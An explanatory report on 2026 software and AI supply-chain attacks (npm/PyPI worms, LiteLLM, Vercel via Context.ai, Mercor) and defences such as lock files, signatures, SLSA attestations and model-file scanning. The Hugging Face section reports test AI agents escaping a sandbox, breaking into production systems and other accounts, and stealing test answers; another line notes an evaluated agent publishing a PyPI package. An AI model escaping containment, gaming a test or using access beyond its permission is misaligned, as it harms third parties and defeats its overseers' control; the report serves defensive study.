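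The worm also spread through Mistral AI, a French company that develops AI models, after infecting one developer's device. Less than four hours after the TanStack release, altered copies of the packages that programmers use to call Mistral's models appeared on npm and then on PyPI. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) explains that the npm copies could not run because a file was missing, while the PyPI copy stole credentials when a program loaded it. Both were removed within hours. LiteLLM was not affected this time because its gateway contacts Mistral's servers directly and never installs Mistral's package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the Mistral compromise.

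Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another victim of the TanStack release. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and that the attackers did not access customers' live systems.

The worm's source code became public on 12 May, so different attackers may have carried out later waves. On 1 June attackers published altered versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages in two batches. They had taken over one employee's GitHub account and bypassed code review, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026). Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that, as at TanStack, the attackers used trusted publishing and so needed no long-lived npm token.

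The packages were parts of the web interface to Red Hat's cloud console. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) states that the company released no new version of the console in that window, that its publishing process removes installation scripts anyway, and that customers do not need to take any action. These assurances apply to people who use Red Hat's products, but the packages were also on a public registry, where anyone could have installed them directly.

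Four days later, 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories went offline. Hackers had planted code that would steal credentials from people who opened the projects in AI coding tools such as Claude Code, according to researchers cited in 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. During the outage, deployments failed for customers who used one of the repositories to deploy programs to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft restored all the repositories as clean and notified a small number of customers. Some researchers think Microsoft had left credentials from a May break-in in place, much as Trivy's team did in March, but Microsoft has not confirmed this, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*. Microsoft's own analysts had published a study of the worm on 2 June, three days before the shutdown.

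In August, another wave started from the packages Keyv and Cacheable. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* (2026) reports 1,136 verified malicious versions of 384 packages as of 4 August and describes these counts as minimums.

In October a related worm reached Tensorlake, a company whose platform runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. Attackers added malicious files to its code under a maintainer's name early on 7 October, and a day later the project's own release process published them as version 0.5.144, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). Tensorlake's isolation did not protect its customers, because developers install the package on their own laptops and build systems, outside the isolated environment, as Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud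 Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out. Victims normally revoke a stolen token first, but the worm could run destructive code if they revoked a stolen GitHub token, so they would do better to disconnect the infected machine before revoking it.

Tensorlake has about 12,000 downloads a week, and researchers spotted the bad release about 11 minutes after publication. That makes roughly 13 downloads, if they come at an even rate. Whether a worm grows depends on how many new publishers each infected release reaches. Let *d* be the downloads per hour, *t* the hours before removal, and *s* the share of downloads that end up on a machine with a usable publishing credential. Each release then infects about

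*R* = *d* × *t* × *s*

new publishers, and the worm grows while *R* is above 1. Suppose that *s* is one in 10,000, an invented figure. A package with Tensorlake's traffic would have to stay up for almost six days before *R* reached 1. One with LiteLLM's traffic would get there in about four minutes, much faster than anyone found the TanStack release. The formula is crude, because the same build systems download a package again and again, and because one infected publisher may control many packages. It does explain why attackers want popular packages, and why even a 20-minute response can be too slow for them.

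A harmful package can also appear without a criminal behind it. An AI agent that Anthropic was evaluating published one to PyPI. PyPI does not review packages before they go live, and their code runs with the installer's permissions whatever the publisher intended. In such a case, the first safeguard is the responsibility of whoever runs the agent and decides what it can access.

### Old keys, automatic updates and excess access

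A stolen long-lived key was enough to publish a false release of LiteLLM, and the same thing had happened a month earlier at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how an outsider used a stolen npm token to publish a version that stayed up for about eight hours. The only change was an instruction to install another, legitimate program, so the harm was slight, but the same token would have let the attacker publish something worse. The later cases relied less on long-lived keys.

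| Supplier, 2026 | How the attackers got in | What published the bad release |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, February | Stolen npm token | The stolen token |
| LiteLLM, March | Malicious scanner in the build system | A stolen long-lived key |
| TanStack, May | Code planted where the release process would reuse it | A short-lived credential from the release process |
| Red Hat, June | One employee's GitHub account | A short-lived credential from the release process |
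| Tensorlake, October | Files added under a maintainer's name | The project's own release process |

Short-lived credentials expire before an attacker who saves them for later can use them, so one stolen from LiteLLM would have been useless if the attackers did wait for days. They do little against someone already inside the release process, who can publish while the credential is still valid. Suppliers that have given up long-lived keys have closed the easiest route, and attackers have moved on to the release process.

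The altered releases spread mostly through automatic updates. Where the times are known, they were available for from minutes to about half a day, so they mainly reached customers whose systems fetched new code almost at once. Waiting a few days before installing updates would have kept most of these releases out, though customers of Trivy's add-on received altered code under a version label they had been using for months.

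Excess access turned small intrusions into larger ones. LiteLLM's scanner could read publishing keys it didn't need. The two OpenAI employees may have needed their repositories for their work, but those repositories also contained the signing certificates.

Large companies were hit too. OpenAI and Red Hat each had an intrusion through one or two accounts or computers, and a company with thousands of employees has thousands of those to protect. Size may matter more to how far an intrusion spreads than to whether one happens. Aqua Security and Red Hat had partly separated the compromised code from the products that customers pay for, which takes staff and separate systems, whereas LiteLLM had everything in one environment. The pattern is loose, because Mistral AI is much larger than a typical small vendor and still passed malicious code to the public. The evidence also comes mostly from organisations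 that could publish an account and hire investigators. Most of the 384 packages on Endor Labs' August list were little-used ones that the worm had republished from maintainers' accounts, and a volunteer among those maintainers would have had to work out alone which credentials had been stolen.

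## Access and data entrusted to suppliers

An attacker can harm a company through a supplier even if the company runs none of the supplier's code. The company may have given the supplier access to its accounts, as when an employee connects an outside tool to the company's cloud storage. It may also have entrusted the supplier with data, as when it sends contracts to a labelling firm. An attacker who breaks into the supplier can then use that access or copy that data.

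The service that holds a supplier's account checks its permission on every request, so if the company withdraws that permission, the next request fails, whoever makes it. Data sent to a supplier is a copy on computers the company doesn't control. Ending the contract stops the company from sending more, but it doesn't bring back the data already sent, and nobody can retrieve a copy that an attacker has taken.

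As an invented example, suppose the chatbot company sends its labelling firm 1,000 documents a month. If the firm never deletes any, an intruder who breaks in after three years finds 36,000 documents. If the firm deletes each one after 90 days, the intruder finds about 3,000. In either case, ending the contract after the break-in does not reduce the number of documents exposed.

Giving a supplier access to company systems often exposes more than giving it copies of data. For example, a connector that searches the company's cloud storage may store no documents, but anyone who steals its credentials can read every file it can access at the time, including files nobody meant to share. Withdrawing the access prevents further reading, but the thief keeps anything already copied.

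### How delegated access works

Suppose an employee wants the chatbot to search files in a Google account through a connector made by a small outside firm. With OAuth, the steps are as follows.

1. The employee clicks "connect", and the connector sends the employee's browser to Google.
2. Google checks the employee's password and second proof of identity, then lists the permissions the connector wants, such as reading files or sending mail.
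3. The employee clicks "allow", and Google issues tokens to the connector firm's servers. An access token typically works for about an hour. A refresh token lasts much longer, and the connector uses it to get new access tokens without asking the employee again.
4. For each task, the connector sends Google a request with its access token. Google checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then answers.
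5. This goes on until somebody withdraws the permission or the refresh token lapses.

The connector firm never sees the employee's password, and the employee can cancel one connector without disturbing the others. But the second proof of identity protects only the sign-in, so a thief who copies working tokens from the firm's servers can use them without passing that check. Changing the employee's password does not reliably cancel the tokens. Because the firm stores tokens for all its users, one break-in can open accounts at many organisations.

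### Context.ai and Vercel

Vercel runs websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems through Context.ai, the maker of what Vercel called a "small, third-party AI tool".

Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the tool, an office suite for consumers in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could let the agents act in their other applications through another company's connection. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google settings appear to have let an employee do that.

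The security company Trend Micro traces the attack to about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer, malware that collects saved passwords and login sessions, infected Context.ai. Neither Context.ai nor Vercel mentions this infection, so it is less certain than what followed. In March Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down.

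Context.ai learned only in April, partly from Vercel's information, that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Turning off the servers did not cancel the copied tokens, because Google decides whether a token for a Google account still works. A supplier can ask Google to cancel tokens, but it first has to realise that someone may have taken them.

According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into an internal environment. The attacker then listed and decrypted some of the environment variables customers had stored with Vercel. Environment variables are settings that a hosting service passes to a program, and they often contain database passwords or API keys.

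Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive" and stores marked values so that no one can read them back. It had no evidence that the attacker had accessed these values, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms security incident after attackers claim access to internal systems*. Vercel also encrypted the unmarked values, but its systems could decrypt them, and the attacker had enough access to use that decryption.

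The marking seems to have protected the customers who used it, though the evidence comes from Vercel itself. Unmarked values could be just as secret, and Vercel told customers to treat any unmarked API keys, database credentials and signing keys as exposed. It has since introduced stronger defaults.

Vercel first found a "limited subset" of affected customers, then a small number of others after searching its logs more widely. The bulletin gives no totals. According to The Hacker News (2026), a seller using the name of ShinyHunters, a known extortion group, claimed responsibility for the attack and asked $2 million for the data.

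Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the case a double supply-chain attack because the attacker used Context.ai to reach Vercel, then Vercel to reach its customers. Those customers had little way of knowing about Context.ai. Vercel itself had no contract with the firm, so a supplier list based on contracts would have missed it.

An administrator could block Context.ai's application at once. Vercel published the application's identifier so that other organisations could look for it, since the compromise may have affected hundreds of the application's users. Vercel's customers needed more time because they had to replace each exposed credential, as with the keys stolen through LiteLLM. Vercel's bulletin warns that deleting the project, or even the whole account, is not enough unless the credentials are replaced first. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, almost six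 months after it first published the bulletin.

The customers could at least replace their credentials, which would make the old ones useless. Most of the data that companies give suppliers cannot be invalidated this way.

### Mercor

Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, holds confidential personal details of the doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts it hires, and confidential information about what each developer is trying to teach its models. WIRED's report *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) explains that developers guard their training datasets closely because the data can show competitors how a model is trained. Mercor works for several rivals at once, so a single break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

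An intruder broke into Mercor through the altered LiteLLM releases of 24 March. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, Mercor writes that the malware gave the intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. Mercor describes its detection as quick, which is too favorable because the access outlasted the releases by about six days. Mercor also calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, but that description fits Trivy.

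#### Confirmed losses and the attackers' claims

By 2 April Mercor had confirmed a security incident connected to LiteLLM and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. Someone using the name Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, was already offering Mercor's data for sale. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports a claim of up to four terabytes. The published samples included what appeared to be workplace messages and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports that Mercor did not immediately answer questions about the claims.

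The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the four-terabyte total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The article presents the total as Mercor's own finding, but the breakdown comes from court filings and the hackers, and Mercor did not confirm any volume in its later statements. It also dates the LiteLLM release to 27 March, three days too late. The samples suggest that the sellers had some of Mercor's data but don't establish how much, and the sellers had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

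Even the sellers' identity is doubtful. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, told WIRED that nothing in the posts connected them to the original Lapsus$. Many criminal groups borrow the name. WIRED thinks the intruder was more likely TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, or somebody connected to it.

Mercor's *Update on Mercor security incident* (2026), published on 25 June, found that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of the company's nearly five million experts, and no employee data. Mercor had no evidence that anyone had used the experts' information for fraud. One lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, which is compatible with Mercor's account because 40,000 is 0.8% of five million.

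Mercor offered the affected experts 24 months of credit monitoring. According to The Next Web, the exposed information may include Social Security numbers, which Americans normally keep for life.

Mercor also reported that the effects on customers' information were very limited because many customers have the experts work on the customer's own platform. If that is right, Mercor lost little customer material because it held little. Customers can't easily check this from outside, though Mercor says it gave each customer the findings relevant to that customer.

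#### How customers and contractors reacted

Meta paused all work with Mercor indefinitely in early April while it investigated. Contractors on Meta projects could not log hours during the pause, so some may have had no work, though Mercor tried to find them other projects. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and told WIRED that the incident did not affect its users' data. Anthropic did not immediately reply to WIRED, and later declined to comment to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

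Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta, which had paused its work with Mercor, ended the relationship after a security review. Mercor wrote in June that all frontier labs (the developers of the most advanced models) had increased their work with it. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor did not count Meta or Meta left later.

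The contractors had less choice than Meta because they had to give Mercor personal information to get work and could not inspect its security. Several sued in federal court in California on 1 April, and HR Dive describes the plaintiffs in at least four of the cases as independent contractors who found work through the platform. By 23 April there were at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

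Some of the plaintiffs' complaints go beyond the breach, alleging that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it trained AI models on recorded job interviews. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law. No court appears to have ruled on the claims yet.

Mercor has kept growing despite the breach. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that investors doubled their valuation of the company to $20 billion in November, and that its chief executive put annualised revenue above $2 billion in June. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July. Mercor lost one very large customer because of the breach and may face further losses in court, but the breach did not deter investors.

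Mercor's fixes include regular replacement of all its credentials, an audit of outside software and round-the-clock monitoring. This suggests that even a company with Mercor's money had lacked some of these controls.

OpenAI had lost less damaging data through another supplier in November 2025. An attacker broke into Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to its API website, and exported a dataset that included some API users' names, email addresses and approximate locations. The dataset contained no chats, passwords or API keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, which could not undo the export, and warned users to watch for fraudulent messages.

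### Hugging Face and a customer's agents

Hugging Face can be all three kinds of supplier to one customer. The chatbot company runs the base model it downloaded from Hugging Face. It may also keep its own fine-tuned adapter in a private repository there, so Hugging Face holds its data. Its build system may hold a Hugging Face token, which a thief could use to reach the company's private files on the site.

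In July 2026 an intruder entered part of Hugging Face's production systems through the service that processes datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that collected credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion but did not know which AI model had powered it.

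Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could carry out advanced cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and took them from its production database. OpenAI's security team had noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two companies made contact.

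Supplier oversight mostly concerns harm that suppliers cause their customers. OpenAI distributes some of its models through Hugging Face, so in this case a customer harmed its supplier. The chatbot company could have questioned Hugging Face thoroughly and still learned nothing about OpenAI's test. Anyone who keeps files with a shared host is exposed to the actions of the host's other users as well as the host's own mistakes.

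Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or applications, and it checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. But the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. On 16 July the company was still working out whether they had also reached customers' or partners' data. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

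If somebody had copied the chatbot company's adapter, replacing the token would have blocked further access but left the thief with the copy. An adapter can also retain details from its training documents, so a stolen copy may expose some of them.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. In two of the accounts they only read material, and they used the other two to store data or relay traffic. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model, restricted access to it, and engaged the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved.

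Hugging Face's recovery would have been difficult for a small vendor to match. Staff worked around the clock and used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack logs because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs inside the company. A five-person host would need a suitable model and the hardware to run it before an attack began.

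### What a customer can take back

After a supplier's breach, the chatbot company can remove code and withdraw access itself if it can find them. An administrator can cancel a connector's permission in minutes, but finding it may take weeks if one employee approved it and told nobody. Replacing a credential takes longer than cancelling a permission because several programs may use it and stop working when it changes. For most other data, the company can only warn the people concerned and ask the supplier to delete what remains.

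| Kind of dependence | What a breach yields | Who can revoke it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code run, as with LiteLLM | Whatever the code can reach on the customer's machines, often credentials | The customer removes the code and replaces the credentials; the registry can only stop new downloads | Minutes to remove a known version; days or longer to replace every credential |
| Access granted, as with Context.ai | Whatever the permission covers in the customer's account | The employee who granted it, the customer's administrator or the account provider | Minutes, once somebody knows the permission exists |
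| Data held, as with Mercor | Copies of what the supplier stored | Nobody can recall a stolen copy; the owner can replace any credentials in it | Hours to weeks for credentials; never for personal details or training methods |

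## Checking what was delivered: hashes, signatures, inventories and scans

A company has more control over a component before running it than afterwards. It can check each *artefact* on arrival, meaning any file that passes along the pipeline, such as a package, container image, dataset or model. Five kinds of check are common, and each settles a narrow question.

| Check | Question | Example from the chatbot |
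|---|---|---|
| Hash | Is this the same file? | The PDF library in tonight's build is the copy the programmers tested |
| Signature | Did the holder of this key or account release it? | The base model comes from the developer named on its page |
| Attestation | How did the supplier build it, and from what? | The gateway package came from its public source code through its usual build system |
| Bill of materials | What is in it? | The container image contains a particular version of the gateway |
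| Scan | Does it match a known danger? | The model file contains no instructions that known attacks use |

These checks don't show whether a supplier is honest or whether a model behaves well. A dishonest supplier can build a harmful package on a well-run build system, sign it with its own key and list its contents accurately.

### Hashes, pinned versions and a short wait

A *hash* is a fixed-length string that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, the usual method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a short script or a 200-gigabyte model. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash. Comparing a delivered file's hash with the published one is reliable only if the published hash is. An attacker who controls the page that lists the hash can replace it with the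 altered file's hash, and the two will match.

*Pinning* means fixing a dependency to one exact version, so that builds don't pick up new releases automatically. A version number alone is a weak pin. Trivy's attackers moved version labels to altered code, but customers who identified the add-on by the hash of its code would have kept the old copy. PyPI had a smaller gap that let maintainers add new files to years-old releases. It now rejects uploads to releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. PyPI knew of no attack that had used the gap.

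A *lock file* is a stronger pin. It lists every package an application installs, including transitive dependencies, with a version and hash for each, and the installer refuses any file that doesn't match. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) on the LiteLLM attack warns that Python's "pip freeze" command does not produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

The same report has the best available figures on how common pinning is. The two altered LiteLLM releases were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure for the length of that window is more reliable than LiteLLM's 40 minutes or Snyk's three hours. At its usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, LiteLLM would have had about 258,000 installs in that time. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs were not pinned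 and fetched the newest version. This is a share of installs, not of organisations, since one busy build system can account for thousands of installs.

A lock file made on 23 March would have protected the chatbot company from the LiteLLM attack. One made late the next morning would have recorded the malicious version with its correct hash, and every later build would have installed it.

A release delay, or cooldown, is a setting that covers part of that gap by making an installer ignore any version published in the last few days. Willison (2026) lists seven common installers for Python and JavaScript that added one between September 2025 and February 2026. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up a password and published altered versions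 of chalk, debug and other packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads. The altered versions were caught quickly and were available for only about two hours, but that was ample time for an automated updater to pick them up.

GitHub also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. This is almost certainly *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* by the blogger daniakash, who counted an attack as preventable if the registry removed the release within seven days. The blogger warns that the review is not a controlled study. The seven-day threshold is also longer than GitHub's three days, although the cases GitHub names all ended within hours. The bigger weakness is that a list of well-known incidents leaves out attacks that nobody has found, and a delay does little against code that lies dormant for months.

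Delaying the installation of new releases works best when researchers and automated tools examine uploads without waiting for victims. Users raised the alarm over LiteLLM, sending PyPI 13 reports, the first after 1 hour and 19 minutes. If everyone waited, fewer people would run a new release during its first days and notice a problem. PyPI does have researchers who examine uploads, and when the same campaign reached another package, telnyx, reports from people on PyPI's trusted list triggered an automatic quarantine. The quarantine still took 3 hours and 42 minutes, so a wait of a few hours would be too short.

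Delaying updates also delays security fixes. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default, and PyPI advises anyone who uses a delay to scan for known vulnerabilities as well. Three more days would make little difference to a typical organisation, since Verizon reported a median time to a complete fix of 43 days.

### Signatures

A supplier creates a digital signature for a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check passes, the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it. That person could have stolen the key, and a small supplier has to keep it safe for years.

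Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an existing account, or a build system proves which project it is working for. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, ties the signature to that identity, and records the event in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces a version for models, in which customers must state the identity they expect when they check a signature. Without that requirement, an attacker could pass the check with a valid signature under the attacker's own name.

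The customer also needs the right public key. Since March, LiteLLM has signed its container images with a single key, and it recommends fetching the public key from a specific commit in its code history, identified by hash. Fetching it by release label is easier, but then the customer relies on the rules that stop people from moving a label to a different commit.

A model is usually a folder of files: the weights, often in several parts, some settings, and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sign the folder as a unit. The signing tool computes a hash for every file and signs the list of hashes, so replacing even just the settings file makes the signature check fail. The signature is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage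 the model. The supplier can sign with Sigstore, a company certificate or an ordinary key. Signing and checking take one command each.

NVIDIA already signs each model version in its catalogue this way. Google (2025) wants to extend the method to datasets and build machine-readable records on top of it, which would speed up the search for affected models after a compromise.

A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the specification, says public hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train. The chatbot company can reduce this risk for its own adapter by signing it as soon as training ends and having its servers refuse anything unsigned. If an intruder at Hugging Face later swapped the file, the company would find out from its own check instead of waiting for Hugging Face to investigate.

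### Attestations and the SLSA levels

*Provenance* is a record of where an artefact came from and how it was made. An *attestation* is a signed statement of these facts in a form that a machine can check. For a package, it might name the source code, the build service and the instructions the service followed. SLSA's *Build* track defines levels for how trustworthy this record is.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
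|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | A provenance record, perhaps unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong source | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes made after the build | Hostile code that gets into the build |
| 3 | A build service that isolates builds from one another and from the signing key | Tampering during the build, including by insiders or with stolen credentials | Harmful source code; unsafe build settings |

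The levels grade the build process, so a program full of mistakes can still reach level 3. SLSA recommends level 3 for most software releases but says that it usually requires significant changes to existing build services. Those changes fall mainly to companies such as GitHub, because small suppliers rent their build services.

### LiteLLM and TanStack under the same checks

The attackers who altered LiteLLM bypassed its build system. According to LiteLLM, they uploaded the two releases straight to PyPI, and the public source code stayed clean. Cesarano and Monperrus instead describe a legitimate build system putting valid signatures on malicious output. LiteLLM's account is more reliable because it is first-hand and fits with the theft of the publishing key.

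An attestation check could in principle have caught such an upload, because a file that never went through the official build can't carry that build's attestation. But PyPI's attestations come with trusted publishing, which LiteLLM adopted only after the attack. Before then, its ordinary releases had no attestations either, so a missing one was not a warning sign, as it would be now.

Comparing the package with the public source would also have exposed the added code. Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM's team checked its earlier versions this way and that an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the work. Few customers would make this comparison for every update.

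TanStack's malicious releases carried valid provenance because the attackers had got their code into the official release process. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, build service and release instructions. SLSA (2026) corrects reports that these were level 3 attestations, as npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2. Level 3 would have required isolation that was missing, since one build could leave files for a later one to use and code inside a build could reach the identity that signs releases.

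A level 3 service would have blocked this route, but the attack began with a setting that ran outsiders' code with the project's own permissions, and SLSA's rules don't cover such settings. GitHub's current path to level 3 also requires developers to call a shared set of build instructions, which shifts trust to whoever controls them. Level 2 still helps against impostor packages, because their publishers can't obtain provenance from the real project's repository.

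A customer who had checked that TanStack's packages came from the expected repository and build service would have accepted the malicious ones. SLSA suggests other measures that would have helped. An alert on any release from a failed build run would have gone off within minutes, because both runs that published malicious packages failed when a test broke. Independent rebuilders build the same source on their own machines and publish the results, so files planted in TanStack's build would not have reached those machines. If a project's builds are reproducible, meaning the same source always gives an identical file, comparing the two results also exposes tampering.

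Running such checks across hundreds of packages takes a lot of work. SLSA describes a way to reduce this work: one trusted verifier examines all the evidence for a package and publishes a single signed verdict. That may suit the chatbot company, which has no staff to examine provenance, although it adds one more supplier to trust.

### Inventories

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets to a software bill of materials (SBOM). The two dominant machine-readable formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP, now have fields for models and data.

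Governments have been defining what an inventory should contain. On 12 May, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission and led by Italy and Germany, published minimum elements for AI inventories (G7, 2026). The text sorts the elements into seven clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. France's agency, ANSSI, expects revisions as AI changes (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). On 29 July, the US agency CISA and many partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It replaces a US list from 2021 and applies to all software, including open-source software, AI and hosted services, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

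A simplified inventory for the chatbot company's adapter might look like this. The values are invented.

| Entry | Value | Can a recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | contract-answers, 1.4 | Only against the company's own list |
| Producer | The chatbot company | Yes, from the signature |
| File hash | SHA-256, beginning 7b1e | Yes |
| File format | SafeTensors | Yes, by inspecting the file |
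| Base model | Exact name, version and hash | Partly: the base model's hash, but not that the adapter belongs to it |
| Training data | 2,000 example answers from the labelling firm, June 2026 | No |
| Training software | PyTorch and an adapter library, exact versions | No, unless an attestation covers the training run |

Recipients cannot verify the inventory entries that matter most for a model's behaviour. An inventory also does not by itself show that there is a problem with a component, so on the morning of 24 March an entry for LiteLLM 1.82.7 would have looked like any other.

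The inventory becomes useful an hour later, when the news breaks and somebody has to work out which of the company's products contain that version. If inventories are up to date, this is a text search. Without them, programmers have to open each container image. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an image can combine several other images and packages from several registries, with no single file that declares them all.

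### Models that run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, Python's long-standing format for saving objects, stores steps for rebuilding them, and those steps can call other functions on the computer. Loading a stranger's pickle file may therefore run the stranger's code, with whatever access the loading program has. PyTorch has traditionally used pickle inside a ZIP file for its models.

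A weights-only format such as SafeTensors removes this danger. The file holds arrays of numbers and a description of their shapes, so the loader has nothing to execute. A company that needs an older model can load it once on an isolated machine with no credentials and save the weights in the safer format.

Some models need separate code, whatever format their weights use. A developer who invents a new kind of layer has to publish the Python code that implements it, because the standard libraries don't yet include it. The loading library downloads and runs that code if the user turns on a "trust remote code" setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined this practice on five hubs, including Hugging Face. They collected about 45,000 model repositories with custom code, identified the files that would run during loading, and applied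 three code analysers and a search for known malicious patterns. They also read about 600 developer discussions. They found widespread reliance on unsafe defaults, uneven enforcement between hubs, and persistent confusion among developers about what the setting permits.

Hugging Face alone hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, so custom code affects roughly 2% of models at most. The affected models include prominent ones such as DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese model that the study gives as an example. A blanket ban on custom code would therefore cause the chatbot company little trouble unless it wants a model that needs such code.

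Hubs scan uploads and publish warnings, but many developers don't act on them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), an Adelaide University study, searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub project | 3,757 (22.1%) |
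| Places in code that name one | 21,313, in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages from projects that name one | 185 |
| Models that others fine-tuned from a flagged one | 419 |
| Hosted applications on Hugging Face that name one | 1,239 |

One flagged text classifier had more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 projects referred to it. Of the 24 models other people had fine-tuned from it, only four had moved to SafeTensors.

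The team then studied how projects use these models. They converted 1,156 Python files, excluding tests, into graphs that trace the model's name through each program, and searched the graphs for recurring patterns. They found 195 distinct patterns in four groups, and no pattern included code to check the model's provenance or sanitize its file. Developers either passed the name straight to a loading function or relied on the library's defaults for safety, and some explicitly switched protections off.

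A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. The one with the most references is Hugging Face's own test file, and the list also includes a popular vision model from its original publisher. Finding a check's name in the code doesn't prove that anybody runs the check. The pattern search looks only for common forms of checking, so it would miss a rare one or one in a separate build step. It is still strong evidence that checking is unusual where developers load models, which is the obvious place for it.

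A scanner usually reads the model file and looks for suspicious functions. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool that runs the model instead. It loads each model in a separate process, feeds it a suitable made-up input, and records the requests that reach the operating system, such as a request to open a network connection. It then works out which requests came from the model rather than the surrounding software, and compares those with 195 attack patterns.

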